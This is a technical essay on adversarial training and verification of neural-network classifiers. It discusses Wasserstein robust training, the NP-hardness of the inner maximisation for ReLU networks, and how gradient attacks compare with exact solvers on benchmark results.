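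In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) assume that the loss is weakly concave. In the notation here, if the weak-concavity constant is ρ, the penalised objective is strongly concave with modulus γ − ρ whenever γ > ρ. This condition is no stricter than γ > L, because ρ is never more than L.

L still limits the step size. When the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian lie between −10 and 1, a penalty of γ = 2 gives h a single peak. But where the loss has curvature −10, h has curvature −12, and a step size of 1/γ = ½ would overshoot the peak and multiply the distance to it in that direction by 5. A step size of 1/12 is safe, though the distance may then shrink by only a twelfth with each step.

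Kinks are the extreme case. The function −|z| has a downward kink at zero, where its slope falls from 1 to −1. It is concave, and subtracting any quadratic penalty makes it strongly concave, so it still has a single peak. Gradient ascent with a fixed step may move back and forth across the kink, so the steps have to shrink. ReLU has an upward kink at zero, where its slope rises from 0 to 1. The penalty is smooth, so it changes the slopes just left and just right of the kink by the same amount. The jump of 1 therefore remains, and no value of γ makes the result concave.

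A network can contain both upward and downward kinks, because a negative weight in a later layer flips a unit's kink. In the 3-SAT network with one hidden layer, the clause terms have downward kinks and the V-shaped terms have upward kinks. An ELU whose scale is not 1 also has a kink that can flip. At scale 2, the derivative given in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) falls from 2 to 1 at zero, which is harmless unless a later layer gives the unit a negative weight.

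### A worked example in one dimension

Take the loss

$$\ell(z)=\text{ReLU}(z)+2\,\text{ReLU}(-z),$$

which rises with slope 1 to the right of zero and with slope 2 to the left. Put the data point at t, slightly right of zero, with 0 < t < 1/(2γ).

At t the penalty is flat and the loss slopes up to the right, so gradient ascent moves right. With a step size of at most 1/γ, it converges to t + 1/γ, where the penalised objective is t + 1/(2γ). But the left branch has a peak at t − 2/γ with value 2/γ − 2t, which is higher whenever t is below 1/(2γ). With γ = 1 and t = 0.1, the ascent stops at z = 1.1 with a value of 0.6, while the true maximum is 1.8, at z = −1.9.

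With a stronger penalty, the ascent goes the wrong way from fewer data points, but such points exist for every γ. They range from 0 to 0.5 when γ = 1, and from 0 to 0.005 when γ = 100.

Suppose we replace ReLU with softplus at sharpness β = 4. Its second derivative is at most 1 and is the same at z and −z, so the new loss has upward curvature of at most 1 + 2 = 3. With γ = 5 there is one peak, at t = 0, and each step with step size 1/5 multiplies the distance to it by at most 3/5 = 0.6. Starting from t = 0.1, the first three steps reach 0.059, 0.035 and 0.021.

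The smooth problem is easy to solve, but its solution differs from that of the ReLU problem. With the same γ = 5 and t = 0.1, the ReLU objective has two equal peaks, at 0.3 and −0.3, and z = 0 is the lowest point between them. Softplus moves the peak to z = 0 by raising the loss there from 0 to 0.52. Smoothing therefore helps someone who trains and deploys the smooth network, but it is a poor way to attack an existing ReLU network unless the smoothing is tight, which requires a strong penalty. At β = 100, the curvature bound in this example is 75.

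### The penalty does not rescue ReLU networks

One bad starting point does not establish NP-hardness, since a cleverer search could try both sides. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalised problem is also NP-hard for ReLU networks, but the lemma they cite covers only the box-constrained problem. A small change to the 3-SAT network with one hidden layer extends the proof to the penalised problem.

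Put the data point at the midpoint of the box, and use the network's output as the loss. Multiply each V by 1 + γ/2, and add steep ReLU ramps that lower the output outside the box, so that leaving it never helps. All corners of the box are equally far from the midpoint, so they all carry the same penalty, γn/8. The penalised objective at a corner is therefore

$$\frac n2+\frac{\gamma n}{8}-(\text{number of false clauses}).$$

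The rounding argument for the constrained problem works here too, because the extra slope of the V's makes up for the penalty saved by moving inwards. If the formula has no solution, the objective is at most n/2 + γn/8 − 1 at every input. For any fixed γ, an exact method for the penalised problem would therefore decide 3-SAT.

Without smoothness, even much less ambitious goals can require very many gradient evaluations. *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* (Ding and Yuan, 2026) studies the search for a point near which some weighted average of gradients is small, which is a weak, local version of a peak. For functions with a Lipschitz gradient, the number of gradient evaluations needed to find a nearly flat point does not depend on the number of inputs. For functions whose values change at a bounded rate but whose gradients may jump, Ding and Yuan prove that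 any deterministic method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. At one fixed accuracy, 100 inputs require more than 10²⁶ queries. The result applies only loosely to ReLU networks, because it concerns methods that learn about the function one point at a time, and an attacker who has the weights knows much more. It also does not apply to randomised methods.

### Where a trained network's curvature comes from

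The loss function also adds upward curvature, on top of any from the activations. With two labels, cross-entropy is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the wrong label's score minus the right label's, and its second derivative in s is at most ¼. Even if s is a linear function w·x, with no activations, the loss can have upward curvature of ‖w‖²/4. For a weight vector of length 4, γ would have to exceed 4 to outweigh this curvature.

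L also changes during training because it depends on the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, doubling the first-layer weights quadruples the largest possible curvature. A γ that is large enough at the start can therefore be too small later.

### From single inputs to a shifted distribution

WRM applies the concavity argument to a training objective that Sinha and colleagues derive from distributionally robust optimisation. This field looks for a model that does well on every data distribution close to the observed one, and "close" needs a definition. Let the cost of moving an input from x to x′ be

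$$c(x,x')=\tfrac12\|x-x'\|_2^2,$$

and let changing a label cost infinity. A transport plan between two distributions P and Q specifies how much probability to move from each point of Q to each point of P. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the average cost of the cheapest plan. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around Q contains every P with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

If the adversary may pick any distribution in this ball, the budget ties all the examples together, because a large change to one photograph leaves less for the others. Duality separates them. With φ_γ(x) for the highest value of the penalised objective at x, the theorem is

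$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\ =\ \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_Q[\varphi_\gamma]\Big\}.$$

One direction is simple. Any P in the ball has unused budget ρ − W(P, Q) ≥ 0, so adding γ times that amount to the average loss cannot lower it, and the sum is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ. The harder direction is to show that some γ makes this bound equal to the largest average loss over the ball, a result Sinha and colleagues credit to Blanchet and Murthy.

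Suppose there are two examples, with linear losses of slope 1 and 3, and ρ = 0.1. The best γ is 5, and the adversary moves the examples by 0.2 and 0.6, which makes the average cost exactly 0.1 and raises the average loss by 1. If the adversary had to move both examples equally far at the same average cost, it would move each by 0.45 and raise the average loss by only 0.89.

Duality does not require smoothness. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) restates a general version whose main condition is that the loss grow no faster than the transport cost, up to constants. With squared distance as the cost, the loss can grow quadratically. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network grows at most linearly, so it meets this condition. The formula therefore holds for ReLU networks, but there is no reliable way to compute φ_γ for them.

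For a fixed γ the same theory gives

$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell]-\gamma W(P,Q)\big\}=\mathbb E_Q[\varphi_\gamma],$$

and WRM minimises the right-hand side over the weights. Whoever trains the network picks γ, and the radius ρ comes out of the training.

### Training on the surrogate

Sinha and colleagues call φ_γ the robust surrogate, because it takes the place of the ordinary loss. To lower it by gradient descent, one needs its gradient with respect to the weights. The peak x\* moves when the weights change, which could make this gradient complicated. But h is flat at its peak, so a small shift of x\* has no first-order effect on the height. What remains is

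$$\nabla_\theta\,\varphi_\gamma(\theta;x)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x^*),$$

the ordinary gradient at the perturbed input. This is an envelope theorem of the same kind as Danskin's, on which Mądry and colleagues relied without satisfying its conditions. Here the smooth loss supplies the differentiability, and strong concavity supplies a maximiser that ascent can approach as closely as desired.

Strong concavity also keeps the peak from jumping as the weights change. Sinha and colleagues show that if the input gradient changes by at most K per unit change in the weights, the peak moves by at most K/(γ − L) per unit change.

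The ReLU example has no such protection. If we replace the slope 2 on its left side with a trainable weight a and keep γ = 1 and t = 0.1, the higher peak switches from z = 1.1 to z = −1.1 as a rises past 1.2. The loss does not depend on a at z = 1.1, but its gradient with respect to a is 1.1 at z = −1.1, so the gradient of the surrogate jumps from 0 to 1.1.

WRM draws a training example, runs gradient ascent on h from that example, and stops at a point where h is within some ε of its maximum. It then takes one gradient step on the weights as though this point were the training example. Sinha and colleagues report that training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

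Their convergence theorem assumes that the gradients of the loss, both in the input and in the weights, are Lipschitz in both. Let F be the average of the surrogate over the data. After T steps, and up to numerical constants, the average squared length of ∇F is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L_\varphi\,\Delta}{T}}\ +\ \frac{K'^2}{\gamma-L}\,\varepsilon .$$

Here σ measures the noise from sampling one example at a time, Δ is how far F could fall from its starting value, L_φ is the smoothness constant of the surrogate with respect to the weights, and K′ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. Quadrupling the number of training steps T halves the left-hand term. The right-hand term is the error from stopping the inner ascent early, and it does not depend on T.

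More inner steps shrink the lasting error geometrically. Near the peak, the shortfall ε is proportional to the squared distance from the peak, so when each inner step multiplies that distance by 0.6, it cuts ε to about 36% of its previous value. The lasting error therefore matters little when γ is well above L, but when γ is close to L, the inner ascent is slow and dividing by γ − L magnifies the remaining error.

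Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, find the same pattern in a setting where deploying a model changes the data, as when loan applicants adjust their finances in response to a scoring rule. They assume that the penalised objective is strongly concave. Their retraining procedure then converges to a stable model if the inner maximisation is exact, and to a neighbourhood of one if it is approximate.

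The theorem for WRM guarantees only that the gradient of F becomes small, which can happen at a mediocre network as well as at a good one. It also assumes that a single L holds for every setting of the weights, over the whole space. No ordinary neural network satisfies this assumption, because curvature grows without limit as the weights grow. In practice the condition has to hold for the weights reached during training, and Sinha and colleagues suggest checking it approximately by computing the Hessian at each training example.

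Later researchers have tried to avoid the concavity condition. Cheng and colleagues point out that WRM's inner problem can have several maximisers when the penalty is weak, and that the method computes perturbations only for its training examples. They update the weights and perturbations in a single loop, and train a second network to produce perturbations for new inputs. Their convergence proof covers any γ, but for weak penalties they assume that the squared gradient of h is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between h and its maximum. The one-dimensional ReLU example violates this assumption too, because the gradient is zero at its lower peak, which is well below the maximum.

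Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, smooths the maximisation instead of the network, replacing the exact objective with an approximation built from random samples. Le proves that its gradients approach valid (sub)gradients of the original objective as the smoothing vanishes. This helps with the jumping gradient, but the exact maximisation is still NP-hard.

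### The certificate

Because the easy half of duality holds for every γ and every ρ, WRM also yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For data drawn from a true distribution P₀, with n training examples, Sinha and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(x_i)+\text{error}_n$$

for all weights, all ρ and all γ at once. Apart from the error term, the bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of moving the training examples to their peaks. At that radius it equals the exact worst-case loss over distributions near the training set.

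The error term, which accounts for having only a sample of the data, is the weak part of the bound. It grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. For a network with a million weights trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4, before multiplying by constants that grow with the range of the weights. For comparison, random guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit the error term when they plot the certificate.

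For a fixed set of test examples, a version of the bound without the error term guarantees that their average worst-case loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ over the same examples. This guarantee depends on φ_γ being correct, which again requires a proven bound on the upward curvature.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* that this requirement confines the certificate to small networks, because bounds on the smoothness of large ones are either intractable to compute or too loose to be useful. The largest data set for WRM in their survey is MNIST. Their own certificate needs no smoothness and works on ImageNet's full-size photographs. But it measures shifts by the Hellinger distance, under which any two distributions with no overlap are maximally far apart, however close their points are. The certificate therefore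 suits changes in how common different inputs are, but it cannot replace a bound on small changes to each input.

### The experiments

Sinha and colleagues first tested WRM on points in the plane. They drew the points from a normal distribution centred at the origin, labelled each by whether it was more than √2 from the origin, and removed those at distances between about 1.09 and 1.84 to leave a gap. About 70% of the remaining points were in the inner disc. The networks had two hidden layers, with four and two units, and used either ReLU or ELU activations throughout.

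They compared WRM at γ = 4 with ordinary training and with training against a single gradient step. They matched the length of that step to the root mean square distance that WRM moved its examples. WRM used 15 ascent steps with both activations. At this γ, the penalised problem was strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network, but this was not guaranteed for the ReLU network.

Since most points are in the disc, a robust classifier should push its boundary outwards into the gap. WRM pushed it further out than the other two methods with either activation. The boundary was close to a circle with ELU and lopsided with ReLU. Sinha and colleagues attribute the lopsidedness to the lack of a guarantee. A simpler explanation is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so with six hidden units its boundary is made of a few straight segments, which would be hard to fit to a circle even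 if the inner search were perfect. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

On MNIST, they trained a convolutional network with ELU activations in five ways: ordinary training, a single-step attack, an iterated version of that attack, PGD and WRM. They set the penalty to γ ≈ 0.74, which made the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other attacks, they set a Euclidean limit to match the distance WRM moved its examples. The iterative methods all took 15 steps, both in training and in the attacks on the finished networks.

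All five networks classified at least 99% of the clean test digits correctly, so adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary data little or not at all. Under PGD attacks, with either a ball or a box as the allowed set, all four adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one. WRM made the fewest, except when the perturbations were large.

Sinha and colleagues also compared how far an adversary facing the same penalty would move the test images. The distances differed by orders of magnitude between the networks, and WRM's were the smallest. Since x\* − x equals the loss gradient at the peak divided by γ, short distances mean small gradients near the data. Defences that merely mask their gradients also have small gradients there, but where the objective is strongly concave, a small gradient at the image means that the peak is near.

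The comparison on MNIST supports the penalised problem as a way to train, at least against perturbations of the size used in training. It is weaker evidence for smooth activations, because WRM and the competing methods all trained the same ELU network, so it doesn't show how WRM would have done with ReLU. The attacks also took only 15 steps, so the measured error rates are lower bounds on the worst-case error rates.

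A last experiment used no neural network at all. A program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart from a table of states and actions, while a penalised adversary perturbed the states it moved to. An episode ended when the pole fell, or after 400 steps. In the original environment, both the robust program and an ordinary one lasted about 400 steps. The differences appeared when Sinha and colleagues changed the physics:

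| Change after training | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier pole | 150.1 steps | 334.0 steps |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 steps | 398.5 steps |

Smoothness did not produce these large gains. The reward was e^(−|b|), where b is the pole's angle from the vertical, and the adversary's goal was to lower it. The adversary's objective therefore had an upward kink at b = 0, which rules out concavity for every γ. The search was still easy because the reward is symmetric around b = 0. If the pole leans slightly to the right, pushing it further right lowers the reward with the smallest perturbation, and the gradient points in that direction.

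## The case that gradient attacks on ReLU networks are good enough

Mądry and colleagues accept that the inner maximisation looks intractable in theory, because the loss is far from concave, but they concluded from experiments that PGD solves it well enough in practice. Researchers who share this view point out that the hardness proofs rely on weights chosen to encode a logic problem, and that nothing in ordinary training favours such weights.

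The loss of a ReLU network lacks a gradient only at kinks, where some unit's input is exactly zero. These points have measure zero, so Mądry and colleagues assume that an attack never lands on one. That is a fair answer to the worry about computing gradients, but it doesn't show that following them leads to the maximum. In the 3-SAT network with one hidden layer, hill-climbing stops at a corner well away from every kink.

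A better argument is that trained networks are close to linear at the scale of the perturbation. If no unit switches on or off anywhere in the box, every score is linear in δ, so FGSM finds the exact maximum in one step, or in nine if there are nine wrong labels to try. Mądry and colleagues report that for small ε the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds a point close to the one PGD finds.

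The number of ReLU units that might switch on or off within the allowed perturbation range gives a rough measure of how close a network is to linear there. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) studied two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLU units, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. An average of 121 units per digit might switch in the network trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss, compared with 546 in the network trained on PGD examples. Both networks are therefore mostly linear within that range, though 121 undecided units still allow up to about 10³⁶ on/off combinations.

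Mądry and colleagues also borrow an argument from cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. If every practical attacker follows gradients, a network that withstands gradient attacks is safe in practice, even if a worse perturbation exists in the box.

### A hundred thousand random starts

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives as its main evidence an experiment that ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the box around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. Each run continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The paper shows the spread only in histograms and doesn't quantify it.

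The runs did not all end at the same peak. Two peaks were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss was convex: it dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The landscape therefore has many separate peaks of similar height, whereas a strong penalty guarantees a single peak for a smooth loss. Finding any one of these peaks may be enough for training, since it matters little which of several equally bad perturbations the network learns from.

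Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD does. However, a small difference in loss can still decide whether the label changes. They tested this on an adversarially trained MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel:

| PGD steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
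| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The longer search fooled the network on another 3.9% of the digits, so one run of 40 steps had missed at least that many.

Gradient attacks leave little room for improvement on undefended networks. One CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 3.5% after 20 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255. A perfect search could lower that accuracy by at most another 3.5 points.

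### Why gradients work on random networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) also supports this side with a theorem. It considers a fully connected ReLU network with a fixed number of layers and a single output, whose sign is the label. The weights are independent draws from normal distributions centred at zero. As the input dimension d grows, the ratio of each layer's width to that of the layer before it must go to zero, while even the last hidden layer keeps growing.

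Take any fixed input x other than zero. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the sign of the output within a distance of

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, ‖x‖/√d is 1/28 of the length of x.

The proof shows that the gradient cannot vanish near x. When x is scaled to length √d, the output rarely exceeds √(ln d), so the flow has to change it by only about that much. A move of length proportional to √(ln d) changes the inputs to each layer very little and can switch off only about ln d of the units that were clearly on, so a large share of every layer stays on. A random matrix that shrinks the dimension this much still passes on a signal in every output direction after losing most of its columns, so the gradient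 keeps at least a fixed positive length throughout the neighbourhood. The flow therefore moves the output steadily towards zero and cannot stop before crossing it.

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, and scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The theorem does not cover these networks, because their weights were trained and all their hidden layers had 100 units. Daniely and Schacham conjecture that the theorem holds even when the widths do not shrink.

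The theorem helps explain why attacks succeed so easily on undefended networks. It is less useful for the inner maximisation, because it guarantees an adversarial example but not the worst one. The proof also depends on a steep slope, and adversarial training tends to flatten the loss around the training examples.

### How an exact solver covers every case

Measuring what an attack misses requires the true answer. Tjeng and colleagues compute it by turning the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let t be the input to a ReLU unit and r its output, and suppose that t always stays between l and u, with l < 0 < u. One binary variable a encodes the unit:

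$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge t,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le t-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If a = 0, the constraints force r = 0 and t ≤ 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, they force r = t and t ≥ 0, so the unit is on.

A unit needs a binary variable only if its sign is undecided. Suppose t = 0.5 + δ₁ − δ₂. If each δ is at most 0.1 in size, t is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the unit is always on and r = t. If each δ can reach 0.3 in size, t ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 and the unit is undecided. Tight bounds l and u therefore save a great deal of computation. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by interval arithmetic, then solve a linear program for tighter ones only where the rough bounds leave the sign undecided.

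The solver then uses branch and bound. It first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation makes the problem a linear program, whose optimal value is an upper bound on the wrong label's lead. If the bound is below zero, no perturbation in the box can produce that label. Otherwise the solver picks an undecided unit and splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one branch and off in the other. It continues until it has ruled out every branch or found a real adversarial example.

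Here is a small case with one input coordinate between −1 and 1, where the wrong label's lead is

$$s(\delta)=\text{ReLU}(\delta)+\text{ReLU}(-\delta)-2\,\text{ReLU}\big(\delta-\tfrac12\big)-2\,\text{ReLU}\big(-\delta-\tfrac12\big)-\tfrac34 .$$

The true maximum is −¼, at δ = ½ and δ = −½, so the network is safe. The relaxation doesn't prove this, because at δ = 0 it allows the first two units to output ½ each, which gives a bound of +¼. Splitting on the first unit creates two branches. In the branch where δ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs δ, and the second and fourth output 0. The third is still undecided, but its output is subtracted, so overstating it can't raise the bound, which is exactly −¼. The branch where δ ≤ 0 is symmetric and gives the same bound. Two branches are therefore enough to verify the network, although its four units could in principle have 16 combinations of states.

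### Attacks compared with exact answers

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their solver on the same test images. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it, either unperturbed or after some allowed perturbation. The last column shows the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding those the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

| Network and training | ReLU units | Limit per pixel | Error found by PGD | True error | Missed by PGD |
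|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, upper bound | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, upper bound | 4,804 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, upper bound | 4,804 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, upper bound | 4,804 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, PGD examples | 400 | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, upper bound | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | at least 18% |

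PGD does well on total error when the box is small, but it misses at least one in nine of the vulnerable images, and the share it misses grows with the box. The four networks in the first rows were each trained for their own limit, so this trend combines the effects of the larger box and the different weights.

For most of the missed digits, the nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the box. Few starting points lead to such an example, and PGD's success rate from a single random start drops sharply for these digits. Restarts would recover some of them. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the edge, so that it looks robust under PGD.

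*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how much closer to the original image an adversarial example could be than the one a gradient attack finds. The tests used a tiny MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten digits and each of its nine wrong labels, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack found a first adversarial example by minimising the distance plus a penalty for not reaching the chosen label. The Reluplex solver then searched for closer examples until it could prove, to a precision of 0.001, that none was left.

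The solver finished 38 of the 90 cases when distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel. In these cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average improvement per case was about 12%, but in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and converged to a poor local minimum.

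The same experiment also gives good evidence for approximate search. Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on PGD examples and compared the 35 cases that the solver finished for both copies. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The solver proved these distances, so they rose because the network improved, not because an attack failed to find closer examples. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer.

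Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017. They now meet in an annual competition, which had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It runs PGD, then tries to prove safety with a relaxation, and never branches. Its results therefore show how many of the known counterexamples a plain gradient attack finds:

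| Benchmark | Counterexamples found by the best tool | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 29 | 29 |
| ReluSplitter (networks rewritten to be harder to verify) | 24 | 24 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 47 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT formulas) | 50 | 34 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 45 | 0 |

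The best tools settled every question in the first five rows, so there are no further counterexamples there. PGD missed none of the counterexamples in the first three rows. This result is the best recent support for the view that gradient attacks are good enough, though the safeNLP networks have only 128 hidden units and 30 inputs.

The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using gadgets like those in the hardness proofs. PGD found solutions to about two thirds of the solvable formulas. Four of the tools gave the right answer for all 100 formulas, so even networks designed to encode puzzles can be solved at this size.

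### When every restart agrees

The zero in the last row is by design. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to train networks that have a known adversarial example near certain inputs, but where PGD and AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, fail to find it. These inputs are meant to catch solvers that wrongly declare them safe. The original collection has 26 networks and 206 such inputs. The networks use ordinary layers and trained weights, so a network can defeat gradient attacks without containing a logic puzzle. However, these networks were trained specifically to defeat such attacks, and nothing suggests that ordinary adversarial training hides adversarial examples this well.

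If 100,000 random starts all fail to reach a higher peak, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.003% of starting points lead to one. But a region with a tiny share of the box's volume can still span most of its width in every coordinate. Suppose a higher peak attracts every start inside a smaller box that spans 90% of the allowed range in each coordinate. With 784 pixels, the smaller box has 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, of the full volume, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all miss it. Mądry and colleagues concede that their experiment does not rule out isolated peaks that are much higher.

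This also happens without deliberate hiding. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but an attack aimed at particular wrong labels succeeded. The loss around these images was quite smooth, but from a large part of the box, the gradient led to the wrong side. Carlini and colleagues saw much the same on their tiny network, where random steps before the descent helped little, but a small first step towards the known best example was enough for the descent to reach it.

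The comparison with cryptography is shaky because an attacker who changes the loss function or runs an exact solver can sometimes find a perturbation that PGD missed, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

### How far exact solvers reach

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in 2026. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines and passes these lines through the network to bound the output, which is much faster than solving a linear program. It runs on a graphics processor, tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, and uses branch and bound where they are still too loose. Ladner and colleagues report that it correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

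Those questions were selected, and full test sets of image classifiers are harder. One benchmark for 2026 came from a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions, 10,000 for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The solver ran out of time on 2,994 questions (5%). It did worst on a wide CIFAR-10 network with changes of at most 2/255, where it proved 60.3% of the images safe and left 14.3% undecided, so the true worst-case accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%. All six networks had been trained to make such proofs easier.

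The limit depends on more than network size. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks of the same design, and needed 3.5 seconds per digit for the one with 121 undecided units and 136 seconds for the one with 546. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but with only 18 questions, some of which let just one pixel change. The competition's vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had fewer than 80,000 weights and a perturbation limit of 1/255.

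Exact solvers are still far too slow to use during training. At 3.5 seconds per image, a single pass through the 60,000 training digits of MNIST would take 58 hours. Anyone who trains a ReLU network adversarially therefore has to rely on gradient attacks, and can use exact solvers only to check the finished network on a sample of inputs.

Smooth activations do not remove this limit. A ReLU unit has two linear pieces that meet at zero. On the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line between the ends of its graph is ½ too high at zero, and splitting the interval there removes the error. The sigmoid is flatter, so the corresponding line is never more than 0.05 from the curve. Halving the interval cuts that bound to about 0.012, but no number of splits brings it to zero. The solver can still settle most questions, because it only has to determine whether the wrong label's lead is positive or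 negative.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered all 266 questions in two benchmarks that mix ReLU and sigmoid units, and 68 of 69 in a third that also contains trigonometric functions. These networks differ from the pure ReLU ones in size and purpose, so the scores do not show which activation is easier to verify. GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, does not appear in the competition's overview of its benchmarks.

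## The case that smooth networks are hard too once the penalty is weak

Sinha and colleagues' contrast between ReLU and smooth networks compares two different problems. Their hardness lemma is for ReLU networks under a box constraint, with no penalty for distance. Their tractability result for smooth networks replaces the box with a distance penalty.

Measuring how much the activation matters requires changing only the activation and keeping the problem the same. The 3-SAT network with V-shaped terms extends to the penalised problem for ReLU, but it needs steep ramps to keep the search inside the box. The version below needs no box and still works after every kink is smoothed.

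### A network that needs no box

Let b(z) be the distance from z to the nearer of 0 and 1. Its graph is a W that touches zero at 0 and at 1, and four ReLU units compute it:

$$b(z)=\text{ReLU}(-z)+\text{ReLU}(z)-2\,\text{ReLU}\big(z-\tfrac12\big)+2\,\text{ReLU}(z-1).$$

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, each with three different variables, define

$$g(z)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(z_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}\left(1-\ell_{j1}-\ell_{j2}-\ell_{j3}\right).$$

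No term in g is ever positive, and g equals 0 exactly at the true-or-false inputs that satisfy every clause. If the formula has no solution, g is at most −1 everywhere, both inside and outside the unit cube. The rounding argument for the V-shaped network also applies here. If rounding moves the three variables of a false clause by a total distance of d, the clause lowers g by at least 1 − d at z, and the W-shaped terms lower it by at least d.

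Now put the data point at the centre c of the unit cube and use Kg as the loss, with K = γn/4. The penalised objective is

$$h(z)=\frac{\gamma n}{4}\,g(z)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z-c\|_2^2 .$$

Every corner of the cube is at squared distance n/4 from the centre, so the penalty at each corner is γn/8. If the formula has a solution, the maximum of h is therefore at least −γn/8. If it has none, the maximum is at most −γn/4, even before subtracting the penalty. Any method that computes the maximum with an error below γn/16 decides 3-SAT, so the penalised problem for ReLU networks is NP-hard for every fixed γ.

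A larger γ doesn't help, because the network's output weights can grow with it. Dividing h by γ leaves (n/4)g(z) − ½‖z − c‖², which does not contain γ.

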